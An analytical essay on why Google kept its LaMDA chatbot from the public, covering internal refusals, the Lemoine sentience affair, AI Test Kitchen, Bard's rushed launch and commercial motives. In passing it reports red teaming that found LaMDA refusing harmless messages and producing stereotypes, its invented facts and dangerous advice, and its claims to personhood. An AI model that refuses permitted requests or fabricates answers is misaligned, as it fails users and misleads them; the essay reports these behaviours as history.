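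LaMDA also made factual and arithmetic errors. In one published example, it correctly answered that the cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin had never landed on the moon, but a few lines later it generated a claim that he had brought back moon rocks. In another, it answered that someone who had 184,624 apples and gave away 18,371 would have six left.

Google also tested LaMDA in two roles, as Mount Everest answering questions about itself and as a music adviser. Raters found 65 per cent of its replies as Everest helpful, up from 18 per cent before fine-tuning, and 57 per cent of its replies as the music adviser, up from 31 per cent. But about 30 per cent of the Everest replies contained claims that no known source supported, and about 7 per cent of the music replies contained broken links.

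The paper calls itself "a recipe" for eventually producing versions fit for specific products, and says that this was not LaMDA's final version. In *LaMDA*, a blog post summarising the research, Cheng and Thoppilan (2022) likewise called it "very early work". The post adds that teams across Google had widely used the pre-trained model in their own research, including work on writing computer programs. The public had no access to LaMDA during this time.

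### Who asked for a release, and who refused

De Freitas and Shazeer, the paper's two best-known authors, had left Google by the time it appeared. According to people who heard them, they had told colleagues that chatbots like theirs would change how people searched the internet and used computers. They spent much of 2020 and 2021 trying to get their chatbot to people outside Google. The table lists the attempts that the Wall Street Journal reported.

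| What the team wanted | What happened | Who says so |
|---|---|---|
| A release of Meena, if only a limited one like that of GPT-2 | Google's leadership refused, on the grounds that Meena did not meet the AI principles on safety and fairness | Gaurav Nemade, a product manager who worked on the chatbot until 2020 |
| Access for outside researchers | Executives refused | Unnamed people |
| Use in Google Assistant, from 2020 | The Assistant team ran experiments, but executives stopped short of a public demo | Unnamed people |
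| A public demo | Executives refused | Unnamed people |

The evidence is strongest for the first refusal. Nemade let the Journal use his name, and the Meena paper lists him as an author, so he was in a position to know. His account also matches what Google wrote about safety and bias in January 2020. But he stopped working on the chatbot that year, so he did not witness later decisions.

The first two rows may also describe the same event, because a limited release like GPT-2's could have meant giving researchers access.

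Adding LaMDA to the Assistant was the most ambitious of these plans. More than 500 million people a month used the Assistant for simple jobs such as checking the weather, so LaMDA would have become one of the most widely used chatbots in the world. It is less clear what Google turned down in this case, because nobody reports a formal decision to keep LaMDA out of the Assistant, or a reason for one. The Journal's sources describe experiments that were not followed by a public demo.

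The unnamed sources say that executives cited the company's standards for safety and fairness as the reason for refusal "in at least one instance", which may well be the one Nemade described. The report gives no specific reason for the other refusals. A Google spokesman told the Journal that the chatbot had been through many reviews, and that the company had barred it from wider release "for various reasons over the years".

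De Freitas and Shazeer grew frustrated and prepared to leave. Unnamed people said that Pichai personally asked them to stay and keep working on LaMDA but did not promise to release it. They left in late 2021 and incorporated Character Technologies that November. Its chatbots play famous people such as Socrates and stock characters such as psychologists. The company released its software in 2022.

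Both men declined to speak to the Journal, but Shazeer had discussed the move in a video interview posted in January 2023, saying they had decided that "we’d probably have more luck launching stuff as a startup". This is the only public explanation from either man in the report, and it fits the unnamed colleagues' account. Startup founders have a reason to make their former employer sound slow, though Shazeer did not say that Google had blocked a release. In the LaMDA paper, a footnote beside both names reads "Work done while at Google", which confirms part of the chronology.

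### Blake Lemoine and the release planned for May 2022

LaMDA became widely known because Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, thought it was a person. He worked in the company's Responsible AI organisation and began talking to LaMDA in autumn 2021 to test it for hate speech, according to BigDATAwire's *Google Suspends Senior Engineer After He Claims LaMDA is Sentient* (2022). He grew concerned when its replies turned to its own rights and personhood. He told the Washington Post that if he hadn't known it was a program, he would have taken it for a child of seven or eight "that happens to know physics".

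According to Futurism, Lemoine first raised the matter inside Google, which disagreed with him, and then went to the press. In June 2022, Google put him on leave after he published transcripts of his conversations with LaMDA. It dismissed him later that summer for breaking its confidentiality policy, according to Fortune (2023).

Google spokesperson Brian Gabriel responded to the claim of sentience by saying that today's conversational models are not sentient, according to a news report that Canal Meio reproduces. He said the models imitate the kinds of exchange found in millions of sentences and can riff on any fantastical topic.

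The published evidence favours Google on whether LaMDA was a person. LaMDA wrote as Mount Everest after a single opening line in which it introduced itself as the mountain, and raters found that 91 per cent of its replies suited the role. Since it could describe itself convincingly as a mountain, its description of itself as a person is weak evidence that it was one. Its design was not unusual either. *Deanthropomorphising NLP* (2022), a paper on whether language models can be conscious, describes it as similar to that of the GPT models.

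The transcript is also less direct evidence than it seemed. Lemoine's document stated that parts of the conversation had been edited "for readability and flow", according to Business Insider's *The transcript used as evidence that a Google AI was sentient*.

Five months earlier, the LaMDA paper had warned that people tend to treat human-like systems as human even when they know the systems aren't, and that this could make people easier to deceive. Lemoine was a software engineer whose job was to test the model, so he knew better than most users what it was.

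The affair may also have affected Google's release plans. Lemoine told the Journal that Google had considered releasing a version of LaMDA at its developer conference in May 2022, but decided against it after his conclusions began to cause controversy inside the company. That order of events is possible, since he had raised the matter internally before he went to the press in June.

Still, Lemoine is the only source for this story. He knew about the internal dispute first-hand, but he may not have known why executives cancelled a launch. He had also lost his job over the affair, and he credits his own warnings with a large part in the company's decision. Google reportedly replied that his concerns lacked merit and that his disclosures had broken its employment and data-security policies. In that reply, it did not say whether it had planned to release LaMDA in May.

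### AI Test Kitchen

At that conference, Google did announce that outsiders would be able to try LaMDA through AI Test Kitchen, an app with a small set of experimental demos running on an improved version of the model. So Lemoine's warnings did not stop every plan to let the public use LaMDA. This does not contradict him, since he may have had a broader release in mind.

Access began in August 2022 with small groups of Android users in the United States, according to Engadget's *Google is taking reservations to talk to its supposedly-sentient chatbot*, with iPhone users to follow within weeks. People had to register their interest and wait. Google (2022) opened registration in New Zealand in October and described the three demos:

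- "Imagine It" asked the user to name a place and offered ways to explore it in the imagination.
- "List It" broke a goal or topic down into smaller tasks.
- "Talk About It (Dogs Edition)" held an open-ended conversation, but only about dogs.

Engadget's *Google's AI Test Kitchen lets you experiment with its natural language model* reported that a Google presenter at the conference told "Imagine It" he was at the deepest part of the ocean, and that the app wrote a short description of a submarine in the Mariana Trench. The dog demo partly tested whether LaMDA could stay on the subject while the user tried to change it. No demo let people talk to the model about whatever they liked, although Google had built it for open-ended conversation.

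Keeping to a few topics also made the model easier to control, because a chatbot that steers every conversation back to dogs has fewer chances to give financial advice or insult a religion. Google added filters for sexual, hateful, violent and illegal content and for personal information. Users could mark a reply as nice, offensive, off topic or untrue, and Google planned to use these ratings to improve later products. It called outside feedback the most helpful next step for LaMDA.

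Before the launch, Google had asked specialists to attack the model in search of further flaws, a practice known as red teaming. They found it could still produce stereotypes about people's gender or culture. It also sometimes failed to answer harmless messages because it could not distinguish them from hostile ones. The company said its protections had "minimised the risk, but not eliminated it".

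Google tightly restricted access to LaMDA in AI Test Kitchen. It kept the weights, chose the users and largely decided what they could talk about. The demos also show that by August 2022 Google would accept some risk of LaMDA giving bad replies in public, at least when the model was confined to narrow tasks. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT in late November, LaMDA's outside users were still limited to these guided demos.

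## Safety, reputation or an unfinished product: why LaMDA stayed inside Google

Less than four months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, Google opened a chatbot built on LaMDA to the public. Sceptics see this quick reversal as proof that safety had never been the real obstacle. The opposite view, that Google withheld LaMDA for safety, depends on four claims:

- LaMDA had faults that could hurt people, and Google knew it.
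- The people who refused to release LaMDA gave those faults as their reason.
- Google gave up something valuable by refusing.
- Google would have released LaMDA if it had not been concerned about the public.

In Google's own tests, LaMDA gave unsafe replies to about one in twenty provocative messages even after fine-tuning, and it made things up. People who had used tools built on it told the Wall Street Journal, in an article reprinted by Fox Business, that the tools sometimes recommended fictional restaurants. Elizabeth Reid, Google's vice-president of search, compared such models to a child who feels obliged to answer and so invents something plausible.

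The other claims depend on what people at Google have said about the decision and what the company did once it had a serious rival.

### What people said before Bard

Iulia Turc, a former software engineer at Google Research, called ethical concerns "the single most important reason" Google had not released the weights, data or code of its language models, and named LaMDA as an example. Turc knew that this could sound like public relations, but believed that everyone in the management chain was genuinely worried about the models "falling into the wrong hands".

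Turc had already left the company and was speaking before Google reversed course, so hindsight did not affect the answer. But the question was about weights, data and code. Fear that a model will fall into the wrong hands is mainly a reason to keep those private, and a weaker reason to refuse a public demo, because the model would have stayed on Google's servers. Turc also said that Google was very sceptical of using generative models even in its internal products. Still, the managers Turc knew may not have been the executives who turned down the demo.

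Google's leaders put more emphasis on reputation. At a staff meeting in December 2022, shortly after ChatGPT's launch, employees asked whether the company had missed an opportunity. Jeff Dean, Google's head of AI, replied that Google faced much more "reputational risk" than a small start-up and was moving more cautiously, according to the CNBC report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Execs Warn Company's Reputation Could Suffer If It Moves Too Fast*. He added that getting facts right was very important for search-like uses, that bias, toxicity and safety were "also paramount" in other uses, and that the technology was not ready for a broad launch.

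Dean and Pichai also told the staff that a mistake would have worse consequences at Google because people have to trust its answers. That could mean trusting users are more likely to get hurt, or that Google has more trust to lose. Gizmodo's *Why Google Isn’t Rushing Forward With AI Chatbots* gave the second interpretation, describing a fear that a misbehaving chatbot would make people doubt Google's other products. The Independent's *Google is not releasing its AI bot competitor to ChatGPT* described a worry that answers would sound legitimate but could be significantly wrong.

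The meeting is good evidence that reputation mattered, because a company looks better protecting the public than protecting its name. *Google SVP says A.I. breakthroughs are accelerating* (Robison, 2022) reports that James Manyika, a Google senior vice-president, referred instead to an "extraordinary range of risks and challenges" when he spoke on stage at a conference that month. But the executives at the staff meeting were not entirely candid either. Executives at a company of Google's size expect such meetings to leak, and these executives had to reassure employees who thought a start-up had beaten them. It would comfort those employees to hear that Google could have done the same but had more to lose.

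### Accounts given with hindsight

Everyone who has explained the decision since early 2023 has known that chatbots became hugely popular, and most have had something to gain from their version of events.

Noam Shazeer, who had pushed for LaMDA's release, blamed fear of embarrassment. In the interview *Universally Accessible Intelligence* (Shazeer and Wang, 2023), he said he had left Google because there was "just too much brand risk in large companies" to launch anything fun. According to Business Insider (2023), he said on a podcast that year that Google had feared the consequences of a chatbot saying something wrong.

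Shazeer had seen the refusals firsthand, but by then he was running Character.AI and competing with Google, so portraying large companies as timid helped him. After returning to Google in 2024, he praised its "excellent, good-hearted leaders" to Fast Company. He left again for OpenAI in June 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Hires Google AI Veteran Noam Shazeer After $2.7B Character.AI Deal* (2026).

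In October 2023, Google executives testified in the federal antitrust case against the company over its dominance in search. They said Google had tried to be slow and cautious with generative AI because of its dangerous power, Alba and Nylen (2023) reported. The Justice Department argued instead that Google had been well ahead in generative AI and had held it back to protect its search monopoly. Lying under oath is a crime, but a lie about a motive is hard to prove, and the executives had a strong reason to stress danger because it helped Google's defence.

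In a 2025 interview with Patel, *Jeff Dean & Noam Shazeer*, Dean said the early chatbots had "all kinds of safety issues" and were too often wrong for a company that judged them by the standards of search. But he also admitted that Google had failed to appreciate how useful they could be for tasks that nobody would give a search engine, such as drafting a note to a vet. Google did know that people enjoyed talking to its chatbot, because employees could use an internal version, and Dean recalled that many of them chatted with Meena over lunch during the pandemic.

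Google co-founder Sergey Brin (2025), in *Google Origins and AI Futures*, told a Stanford audience that the company had "messed up" by investing too little after it published the Transformer paper, and that it had been "too scared to bring it to people because chatbots say dumb things". The phrase "dumb things" suggests that Google feared embarrassment more than harm to people, although the remark was casual.

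Brin is more believable because people seldom gain much by admitting a mistake. But he gave up his management role at Alphabet in December 2019, just before Google announced that it would not release Meena, so he may not have seen the later refusals firsthand.

Pichai, who was chief executive throughout, defended the decision on the podcast Cheeky Pint in April 2026. He said the version of LaMDA he had seen was "a lot more toxic" and that Google "couldn't have possibly put it out at that time". He said Google had restricted LaMDA in AI Test Kitchen because the company did not have a version fully trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that adjusts a model to produce the replies people prefer. He thought Google's experience with search had also given it "a higher bar, maybe" for product quality.

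The technical part of Pichai's explanation is consistent with the LaMDA paper. Google had trained LaMDA to score its own draft responses and discard the low-scoring ones, which is a different method. His description of the chatbot as "toxic" is harder to reconcile with the fine-tuned model's published safety score. Pichai did not say when he had tried the chatbot, so he may have been remembering an earlier version.

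Pichai also said Google had been "figuring out how to get it out". That is believable for 2022, when the company was preparing AI Test Kitchen, but hard to reconcile with the earlier refusals. Pichai was the person most responsible for the decision, so he benefits if people think he had no choice.

### One bad answer, three reasons to wait

These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the same bad reply can be dangerous, embarrassing and a defect in the product.

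| Reply | Who could get hurt | What Google could lose | What is wrong with the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadly advice about scuba diving | The diver | A lawsuit, and trust in its other answers | It is unreliable on factual questions |
| A racist joke | The people it mocks | Its good name, within hours | Many customers would refuse to use it |
| An invented restaurant | Hardly anyone | A little trust | It fails at a simple task |

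An executive who says that a chatbot was too toxic to release could be worried about harm to other people, the company's reputation or the quality of the product. "Reputational risk" and "brand risk" are clearer, because they refer to the company's own losses. Turc's fear of the technology falling into the wrong hands is about harm to other people, and Pichai's "acceptable product quality" is about the product.

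Dean and Shazeer both cited reputation as a reason Google kept LaMDA unreleased. In 2022 and 2023, Dean was defending Google's caution, while Shazeer was running a company that benefited from it. Because their interests were opposed, their agreement is better evidence than either statement alone. Nobody with comparable knowledge has said that reputation was unimportant.

Shazeer also pointed out that how much a false answer matters depends on the product. A chatbot acting as a doctor has to be very careful about the truth, he said, but for an artificial friend, making things up is "a feature". If inaccuracy had been Google's only objection, the company could have offered LaMDA as entertainment, as Shazeer did with similar technology at Character.AI.

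Dean's account suggests that Google didn't release LaMDA as a toy because it was thinking about chatbots as a search company. But even in a toy, offensive replies would have been a problem for the people they insulted and for Google's reputation. So the product being unfinished better explains why LaMDA stayed out of search than why Google did not release it in some other form.

### What Google thought it was giving up

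Google clearly lost something by waiting. But a loss is evidence of restraint only if the company expected it.

Google knowingly risked losing two of its best researchers, Shazeer and De Freitas, when it would not promise them that it would release LaMDA. It later brought Shazeer back through a $2.7 billion deal with Character.AI, a price it could not have foreseen in 2021.

The larger loss was the chance to launch the first hugely popular chatbot, which Google's leaders say they did not foresee. Dean says they underrated how useful a chatbot would be, Brin says they did not take the underlying technology seriously enough, and Pichai says its promise "wasn't entirely fully obvious". Shazeer and De Freitas had told colleagues that chatbots would revolutionise search, but the leaders may not have believed it.

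If Google's leaders thought they were passing up only a modest experiment, withholding LaMDA was a weak example of what AI Impacts calls a resisted temptation. They may even have expected to gain by waiting, because a chatbot that answers questions directly could reduce Google's income from search advertising.

### Bard as a test

ChatGPT gave Google much more to lose by waiting but did not fix LaMDA's faults. Google's next steps are therefore a fairly good test of how much those faults had mattered in its decision not to release LaMDA.

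Google's leaders declared a "code red" in December 2022, the same month Dean said the technology was not ready. They reportedly gave a team 100 days to build a competitor. Sissie Hsiao, a Google vice-president, said the company wanted "quality over speed, but fast", according to Quartz.

On 6 February 2023, Pichai announced Bard, an experimental chatbot powered by LaMDA (Fortune, 2023). The next day, Microsoft presented a version of its Bing search engine that used OpenAI's technology. Google opened Bard to the public in March.

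Before the public could use Bard, it wrongly credited the James Webb Space Telescope, in a Google advertisement, with the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system. Google's shares fell by 8 per cent, or about $100 billion, after an "underwhelming" presentation in Paris on 8 February, according to the encyclopaedia article *Google Gemini*. Newman, in *"Intense" Google All-Hands Meeting*, puts the fall at 9 per cent and blames the factual error.

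The fall seems to confirm what Dean had said about reputational risk, since few start-ups could lose that much over one wrong answer. But investors may have cared less about the telescope error than about signs that Google had fallen behind Microsoft, in which case they were punishing Google for having been too cautious.

Employees were unhappy too. On 2 March, they asked their leaders about the company's plans for AI and search (Mollman, 2023). Jack Krawczyk, Bard's product lead, told them that "Bard is not search" but a creative companion, though he admitted that "we can't stop users from trying to use it like search".

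Elias (2023) observed in *Google execs tell employees in testy all-hands meeting* that executives seemed to be moving away from their earlier focus on search. This shift mattered because Dean had said that accuracy was especially important in products like search. By describing Bard as something other than search, Google lowered the standard Bard had to meet without making its answers more accurate.

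Google told the Journal that it often reassesses its conditions for releasing a product, and that with so much excitement about chatbots it wanted testers to have Bard even if it wasn't perfect. This is strong evidence that LaMDA wasn't held back merely because it was unfinished. A company waiting for its engineers to finish should launch when they finish rather than when the public gets excited about a competitor. Google said it had improved LaMDA's safety and accuracy over the years, but it did not claim that a breakthrough between December and February had made the launch possible.

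A company that cares about the public may still release its model after a rival releases a similar one, because the second product may add little harm. But this argument is weaker for chatbots than for voice cloners. Bad diving advice from a chatbot endangers whoever asks for it, and Google could reach many people who had never tried ChatGPT. They might also be more likely to believe the advice because it came from Google.

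The dangers were also real. Within weeks of launching its Bing chatbot, Microsoft had to limit the length of conversations after users reported disturbing replies. This made Google's earlier caution look sensible, though Google was by then abandoning some of it.

### How Google reviewed Bard

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) reported in January that ChatGPT's popularity was pushing Google and Meta to move faster, which could compromise safety. It cited a New York Times report that Google had proposed a "green lane" to shorten its process for assessing and reducing harm. One Meta employee said staff were circulating memos calling for faster approval of AI products.

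The fullest account of what changed at Google is Bloomberg's April 2023 investigation, which Insurance Journal reprinted as *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023). It draws on internal documents and accounts from 18 current and former employees.

One employee who tested Bard before its launch called it "a pathological liar". Another found that it regularly gave advice on landing a plane that would have led to a crash, and a third found that its answers about scuba diving would probably have caused serious injury or death. In February an employee posted an internal message calling Bard "worse than useless" and asking Google not to launch it. Nearly 7,000 people viewed the message, and many agreed that Bard's answers were contradictory or badly wrong.

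Google gives its products scores meant to show whether they are ready for release. In December Jen Gennai, who led the company's AI governance, told the group responsible for upholding its AI principles that they might have to compromise on some scores to speed up launches. Child safety still required 100 per cent. For fairness, Google's term for reducing bias, she suggested that "80, 85 percent, or something" might be enough instead of 99. Bloomberg does not explain whether the score is the percentage of tests a product passes, but if it is, her suggestion would allow 15 to 20 failures in every 100 tests instead of one.

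In March, members of Gennai's team concluded that Bard was not ready because it could cause harm, and she overruled them, according to people familiar with the matter. *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*, a New York Times article reprinted in Communications Today, also reports that two Google reviewers tried to stop the launch because they believed the chatbot made inaccurate and dangerous statements. Ten months earlier, ethicists and other employees at Microsoft had raised similar concerns about the company's planned chatbot, but Microsoft launched it anyway.

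Gennai said the decision was not hers alone. By her account, she added to the reviewers' list of risks and sent the analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business. They approved a limited experimental launch with further training, stronger safeguards and disclaimers. A Google spokesperson said responsible AI remained a top priority. Some employees thought the company had done enough checks and that Bard was safer than competing chatbots.

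Her reply bears more on who was responsible than on what happened. Reviewers said Bard was not ready, and people above them launched it. Still, if her account is right, those people had read about the risks and took some steps to reduce them.

Employees also told Bloomberg that Google's leaders thought the public might forgive a new product's faults if the company called it an "experiment". If this is true, it is the best clue to what worried the leaders, because the label reduces the blame for a bad answer much more than it reduces the harm. Some users will read the warning and check Bard's answers, but the label doesn't improve the answers themselves, such as its advice on landing a plane.

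Employees told Bloomberg that before ChatGPT, Google had been cautious about the technology's power and about the ethics of building it into search. When product teams tried to explain why Google had been slow, they tended to cite its public commitment to ethics. This account is more significant because many of the employees had reason to be bitter, and people who want to embarrass their employer have no obvious reason to invent evidence of its caution. Staff who worked on ethics said managers had told them not to get in the way of new products, and the responsible AI team had lost at least three members in layoffs that January.

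Gaurav Nemade, the former product manager who said that Google had refused to release Meena for safety and fairness reasons, told Bloomberg that he saw "some positive changes" from the code red. He evidently thought some of the earlier caution was not worth keeping, but he had not called it a pretence.

### MusicLM

Google also changed its mind about MusicLM, a model that turns a written description into music. When its researchers published their paper in January 2023, they warned that the model might misappropriate creative work and said they had no plans to release it. In May, Google let people who signed up try the model in AI Test Kitchen.

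The public version of MusicLM refused requests for particular artists or for vocals, so Google had at least added a safeguard aimed at the danger its researchers had described. The restriction also made a lawsuit from the music industry less likely. As with Bard, Google found a form of release it could accept within months of ChatGPT's launch, whereas it had spent more than two years looking for one for Meena and LaMDA.

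### Was the caution ever about safety?

Sceptics of the safety explanation can point to Google's own words, since Dean, Shazeer and Brin all described a fear of looking bad. They can also point to how quickly Google then reversed course. It launched Bard over its reviewers' objections and, according to employees, relied partly on a label to limit the blame.

Google's reported refusal to give outside researchers access to the chatbot also supports the sceptics. The chatbot's insults would hardly have harmed a few experts, but those experts could have published embarrassing examples. Google might have worried that the weights would leak if it shared them, but it could have let researchers use the model on its own servers instead.

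A more charitable view is that Google's concern for safety was real but had limited weight. It helped stop a release while waiting seemed unlikely to lose Google ground to competitors, but was not enough once that risk grew. Google had cited safety and bias in January 2020, almost three years before it had to explain falling behind ChatGPT. It also put real work into making LaMDA's replies safer. Even during the code red, it kept its strictest standard for child safety.

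The charitable view better describes what people at Google believed, since Turc, Nemade and the disgruntled employees in Bloomberg's reporting are unlikely all to have described a concern that did not exist. But the sceptics better explain why Google kept LaMDA unreleased. Safety explains the decision only if it changed the outcome, and fear for Google's reputation could have kept LaMDA inside the company on its own. Nobody who took part in the decision has said that Google would have released LaMDA if the only risk had been to its reputation.

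## Commercial reasons: protecting a business and keeping methods from rivals

Google also had a financial reason to keep LaMDA off the market, because people who get their answers from a chatbot may stop clicking on the advertisements beside search results. Protecting methods from rivals, which critics often mention alongside this motive, doesn't require a company to withhold its chatbot, because the company can sell it without explaining how it was built.

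### What a direct answer does to search advertising

Search brought in more than $160 billion in 2022, about 60 per cent of the revenue of Google's parent company, Alphabet (Kahn, 2023, *Inside Google’s scramble to reinvent its $160 billion search business*). Google makes this money when people click on ads. Someone looking for running shoes sees a page of links, some of them ads, and may click on several before choosing a pair. A chatbot that recommends a pair leaves less room for ads and less reason to click on one.

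Putting an ad inside the answer is also awkward. TheWrap's *Why Google Ceded the Race to Debuting a Superior Chatbot*, published soon after ChatGPT's launch, pointed out that a user who had just received an answer would immediately see an ad urging them to go somewhere else. In July 2023 Elizabeth Reid, Google's vice-president of search, told Kahn that the company was still experimenting with where to put ads around AI answers.

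In 1962 the economist Kenneth Arrow argued that a monopolist gains less from a new product than a newcomer does, because some of the new profit replaces profit the monopolist already had. Suppose a company makes a profit of $100 billion a year from search. A chatbot with no competitors would add $60 billion a year but cut the profit from search to $60 billion. The table uses these invented numbers to show the company's yearly profit in billions of dollars, before the cost of launching.

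| Situation | Company does nothing | Company launches a chatbot | Gain from launching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody else has a chatbot | 100 | 60 + 60 = 120 | 20 |
| A newcomer has already launched one | 60 | 60 + 30 = 90 | 30 |

A newcomer with no search business would gain the full 60 by launching first. If launching costs 25, including computing and the risk of a scandal, the newcomer launches and the search company waits. Once the newcomer has launched, the search company loses 40 whatever it does, but it can still win half of the chatbot market. That half is worth 30, which is more than the cost of launching, so the search company launches too.

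This resembles what Google did, but a company would delay like this only if it felt safe at first. If it knew that a newcomer was coming, and could keep the newcomer out by launching first, it would compare 120 with 60 and hurry to launch. So protecting search explains Google's delay only if its leaders believed both that chatbots threatened search and that nobody else would soon release a good one.

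Microsoft's search engine, Bing, had never held more than 3 per cent of the market, and the company told investors that each extra percentage point of search advertising was worth $2 billion. *The Inference Cost Of Search Disruption* (Patel and Ahmad, 2023) reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, predicted that the gross margin of search was going to "drop forever". This troubled Microsoft much less than it would have troubled Google, because Microsoft had little search profit to lose.

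### What an answer cost in early 2023

A chatbot also costs more to run than a search engine, because it has to compute each new piece of its reply, while a search engine looks up results in an index it has already built. *For tech giants, AI like Bing and Bard poses billion-dollar search problem* (2023), a Reuters report carried by Inquirer Business, quotes Alphabet's chairman, John Hennessy, as saying that an exchange with a large language model probably cost ten times as much as an ordinary search. It also quotes an estimate by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that ChatGPT cost a couple of cents or more per conversation.

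Estimates of the effect on Google's profits were much further apart. Patel and Ahmad, of the research firm SemiAnalysis, calculated that Google earned 1.61 cents from an average search and spent 1.06 cents on it, leaving 0.55 cents. They estimated that a ChatGPT reply cost 0.36 cents in computing. Adding such a reply to every search would therefore have used up nearly two-thirds of that profit, or $36 billion a year. The investment bank Morgan Stanley expected only $6 billion in extra costs by 2024 if a chatbot handled half of Google's searches with 50-word answers.

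Most of the gap comes from counting searches differently. Patel and Ahmad assumed 320,000 searches a second, or about 10 trillion a year, while Morgan Stanley used 3.3 trillion. Kahn's figure of 8.5 billion searches a day is close to Morgan Stanley's. At 0.36 cents each, 3.3 trillion replies would cost about $12 billion, and half that many would cost $6 billion, as Morgan Stanley expected. The match is partly luck, because the two firms assumed answers of different lengths. Patel and Ahmad called their $36 billion scenario a thought experiment that would never happen. Reuters reports a more realistic SemiAnalysis figure of $3 billion, which allows for Google's in-house chips and other savings.

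Even $6 billion was a tenth of Alphabet's 2022 profit, so cost was a good reason not to put LaMDA into every search. But a demo handling 100,000 conversations a day, at two cents each, would have cost only about $2,000 a day, so cost was a poor reason to refuse one. Patel and Ahmad estimated that ChatGPT, with an assumed 13 million daily users, cost about $694,000 a day. That is roughly $250 million a year, or less than half of one per cent of Alphabet's profit.

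Google also launched Bard on a cheaper, smaller LaMDA model that needed much less computing power. Hennessy called the expense "a couple year problem at worst".

### Did Google withhold LaMDA to protect search?

Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded the AI laboratory DeepMind and left Google in 2022, told the Washington Post that Google had been unwilling to undermine its existing revenue. "It's not that they were cautious," he said. Suleyman had worked at Google while it was withholding LaMDA, but he launched a rival chatbot the same week his remark appeared.

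Soon after ChatGPT's launch, Blake Lemoine, the engineer who thought LaMDA was a person, told TheWrap that Google would "just bite the bullet and release LaMDA" if a competing product ever became a real threat. His prediction held up when Google announced Bard about two months later. This suggests that competition mattered, but it is weaker evidence of why Google had waited, since a company that had held back to protect its reputation might also have responded to a rival by releasing its model.

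The most direct evidence is in a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by Fox Business. Current and former employees and others familiar with Google said its executives worried that public AI demos could endanger the company's reputation and its search advertising. A demo could hurt advertising by giving people an alternative to search, or by making them trust Google less. The second explanation fits better, because the report traces the worry to years of controversy over bias, accuracy and Lemoine's claims. If so, the executives' motive was reputational, since they feared a scandal that would cost Google money.

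Kahn and TheWrap argue that chatbots fitted badly with Google's advertising, but neither quotes anyone who heard an executive give that as the reason for keeping LaMDA private. Gaurav Nemade, LaMDA's former product manager, told TheWrap that Google thinks a lot about damage to its reputation. Jack Krawczyk, who worked on Google Assistant before he led Bard's product team, told Kahn that unreliable answers had held back the idea of using LaMDA in Assistant. Krawczyk still worked for Google, so he had a reason to prefer that explanation.

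Some of the refusals are hard to explain as attempts to protect Google's search business. Google reportedly turned down outside researchers, who were too few to affect its advertising income. Meena, the 2020 version, mostly made small talk and was hardly a substitute for a search engine. Google also published a lot about how to build a chatbot, which would have been foolish if it expected chatbots to ruin its main business.

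The antitrust case over search tested the accusation that Google had deliberately delayed a useful technology. According to *Google and the government agree that it hid its AI dominance* (Alba and Nylen, 2023), the Justice Department had to show that Google had harmed consumers, and proving such a delay would have been one way to do so. The department relied heavily on how fast Google moved once Microsoft started competing.

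Prabhakar Raghavan, who ran Google's search business, testified that offering the technology had not yet been "responsible" because of concerns about factuality and toxicity. Like the other executives' testimony, this helped Google's defence. In August 2024 the judge, Amit Mehta, ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly. He treated Bard as an example of competition improving search, since Google had sped up its launch to beat Microsoft by a day. That supports the government's account of why Google hurried the launch but doesn't explain the earlier delay.

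Gulf Times' *Google ruling shows how tech can outpace antitrust enforcement* reports that Mehta, in a later ruling on remedies, wrote that no witness at the 2023 trial had cited AI as a near-term threat to search. Google's witnesses had a reason not to mention such a fear, since admitting it would have strengthened the government's case, but witnesses from competing companies had no such reason. If even they saw no near-term threat a year after ChatGPT's launch, Google's executives are less likely to have seen one in 2020.

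The leaders' later statements don't fit the idea that they were deliberately protecting the business very well either. Dean, Brin and Pichai have all said that they underestimated chatbots, and people don't usually withhold a product to stop a threat they haven't noticed. However, it is also more comfortable to admit poor foresight than to admit blocking a useful invention.

A weaker version of the accusation is more believable. By Arrow's argument, a company with a very profitable old product has less reason to hurry a new one, even if nobody is plotting against it. Former employees described something like this to Kahn. One said that Google set the bar for new ideas "so high in terms of impact" that almost nothing could clear it. Praveen Seshadri, who joined Google when it bought his startup and left in early 2023, wrote that advertising was a "money-printing machine" whose growth hid the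 company's other faults.

This kind of indifference would leave little evidence in documents or testimony. It can also last after a company starts releasing chatbots. By 2025, Google was offering chatbots to defend its search business. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a Google DeepMind engineer who said that the company was preoccupied that year with protecting its search traffic and beating OpenAI at chat, and neglected coding.

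Chatbots have so far done less damage to Google's search business than many people predicted. In a 2025 ruling, Mehta wrote only that they "may be having some impact" on the use of search engines, according to Tech Policy Press' *How AI Upended a Historic Antitrust Case Against Google*. In 2026 Pichai, in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, reported strong earnings momentum in Search while the company's Gemini app had more than 950 million monthly users. Chatbots may also be compatible with ads, which OpenAI was testing by March 2026, according to Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026). But none of this shows what Google's leaders expected in 2021, and even exaggerated fears could have affected their decisions.

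Google's search advertising business probably made it less eager to turn LaMDA into a product, especially one that answered questions. But the evidence that advertising was the deciding factor in any of the reported refusals is weak, and weaker than the evidence for fear of embarrassment.

### OpenAI's silence about GPT-4

OpenAI began selling access to GPT-4 in March 2023 but left the model's size, hardware, training data and training method out of its technical report. The company cited competition and the safety implications of large models. Four years earlier, it had published a technical paper on GPT-2 but withheld the full model.

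Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder, defended the change in an interview with The Verge, quoted in Fox Business' *Google, OpenAI to restrict public AI research releases as competition heats up*. He said the company had been "wrong" to share its research so openly. He argued that if AI was eventually going to be extremely powerful, "it just does not make sense to open-source". He added that OpenAI still gave information to academic and research institutions to help develop safeguards.

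Sutskever's argument differs from the usual worry about misuse. A fraudster who wants GPT-4 to write phishing emails doesn't need to know how many parameters it has. That information helps other laboratories, and he feared that laboratories would eventually build something dangerous. Someone who fears this has a real safety reason to keep methods private while selling the model.

The laboratories OpenAI would want to slow down for safety's sake were also its competitors. Silence about GPT-4 therefore served OpenAI's two stated reasons, safety and competition, equally well, so readers cannot tell from the silence alone which mattered more. Sharing details with outside safety researchers is modest evidence for the safety reason, as long as those researchers could criticise OpenAI publicly. OpenAI deserves some credit for admitting that competition was a reason, since it could have mentioned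 only safety.

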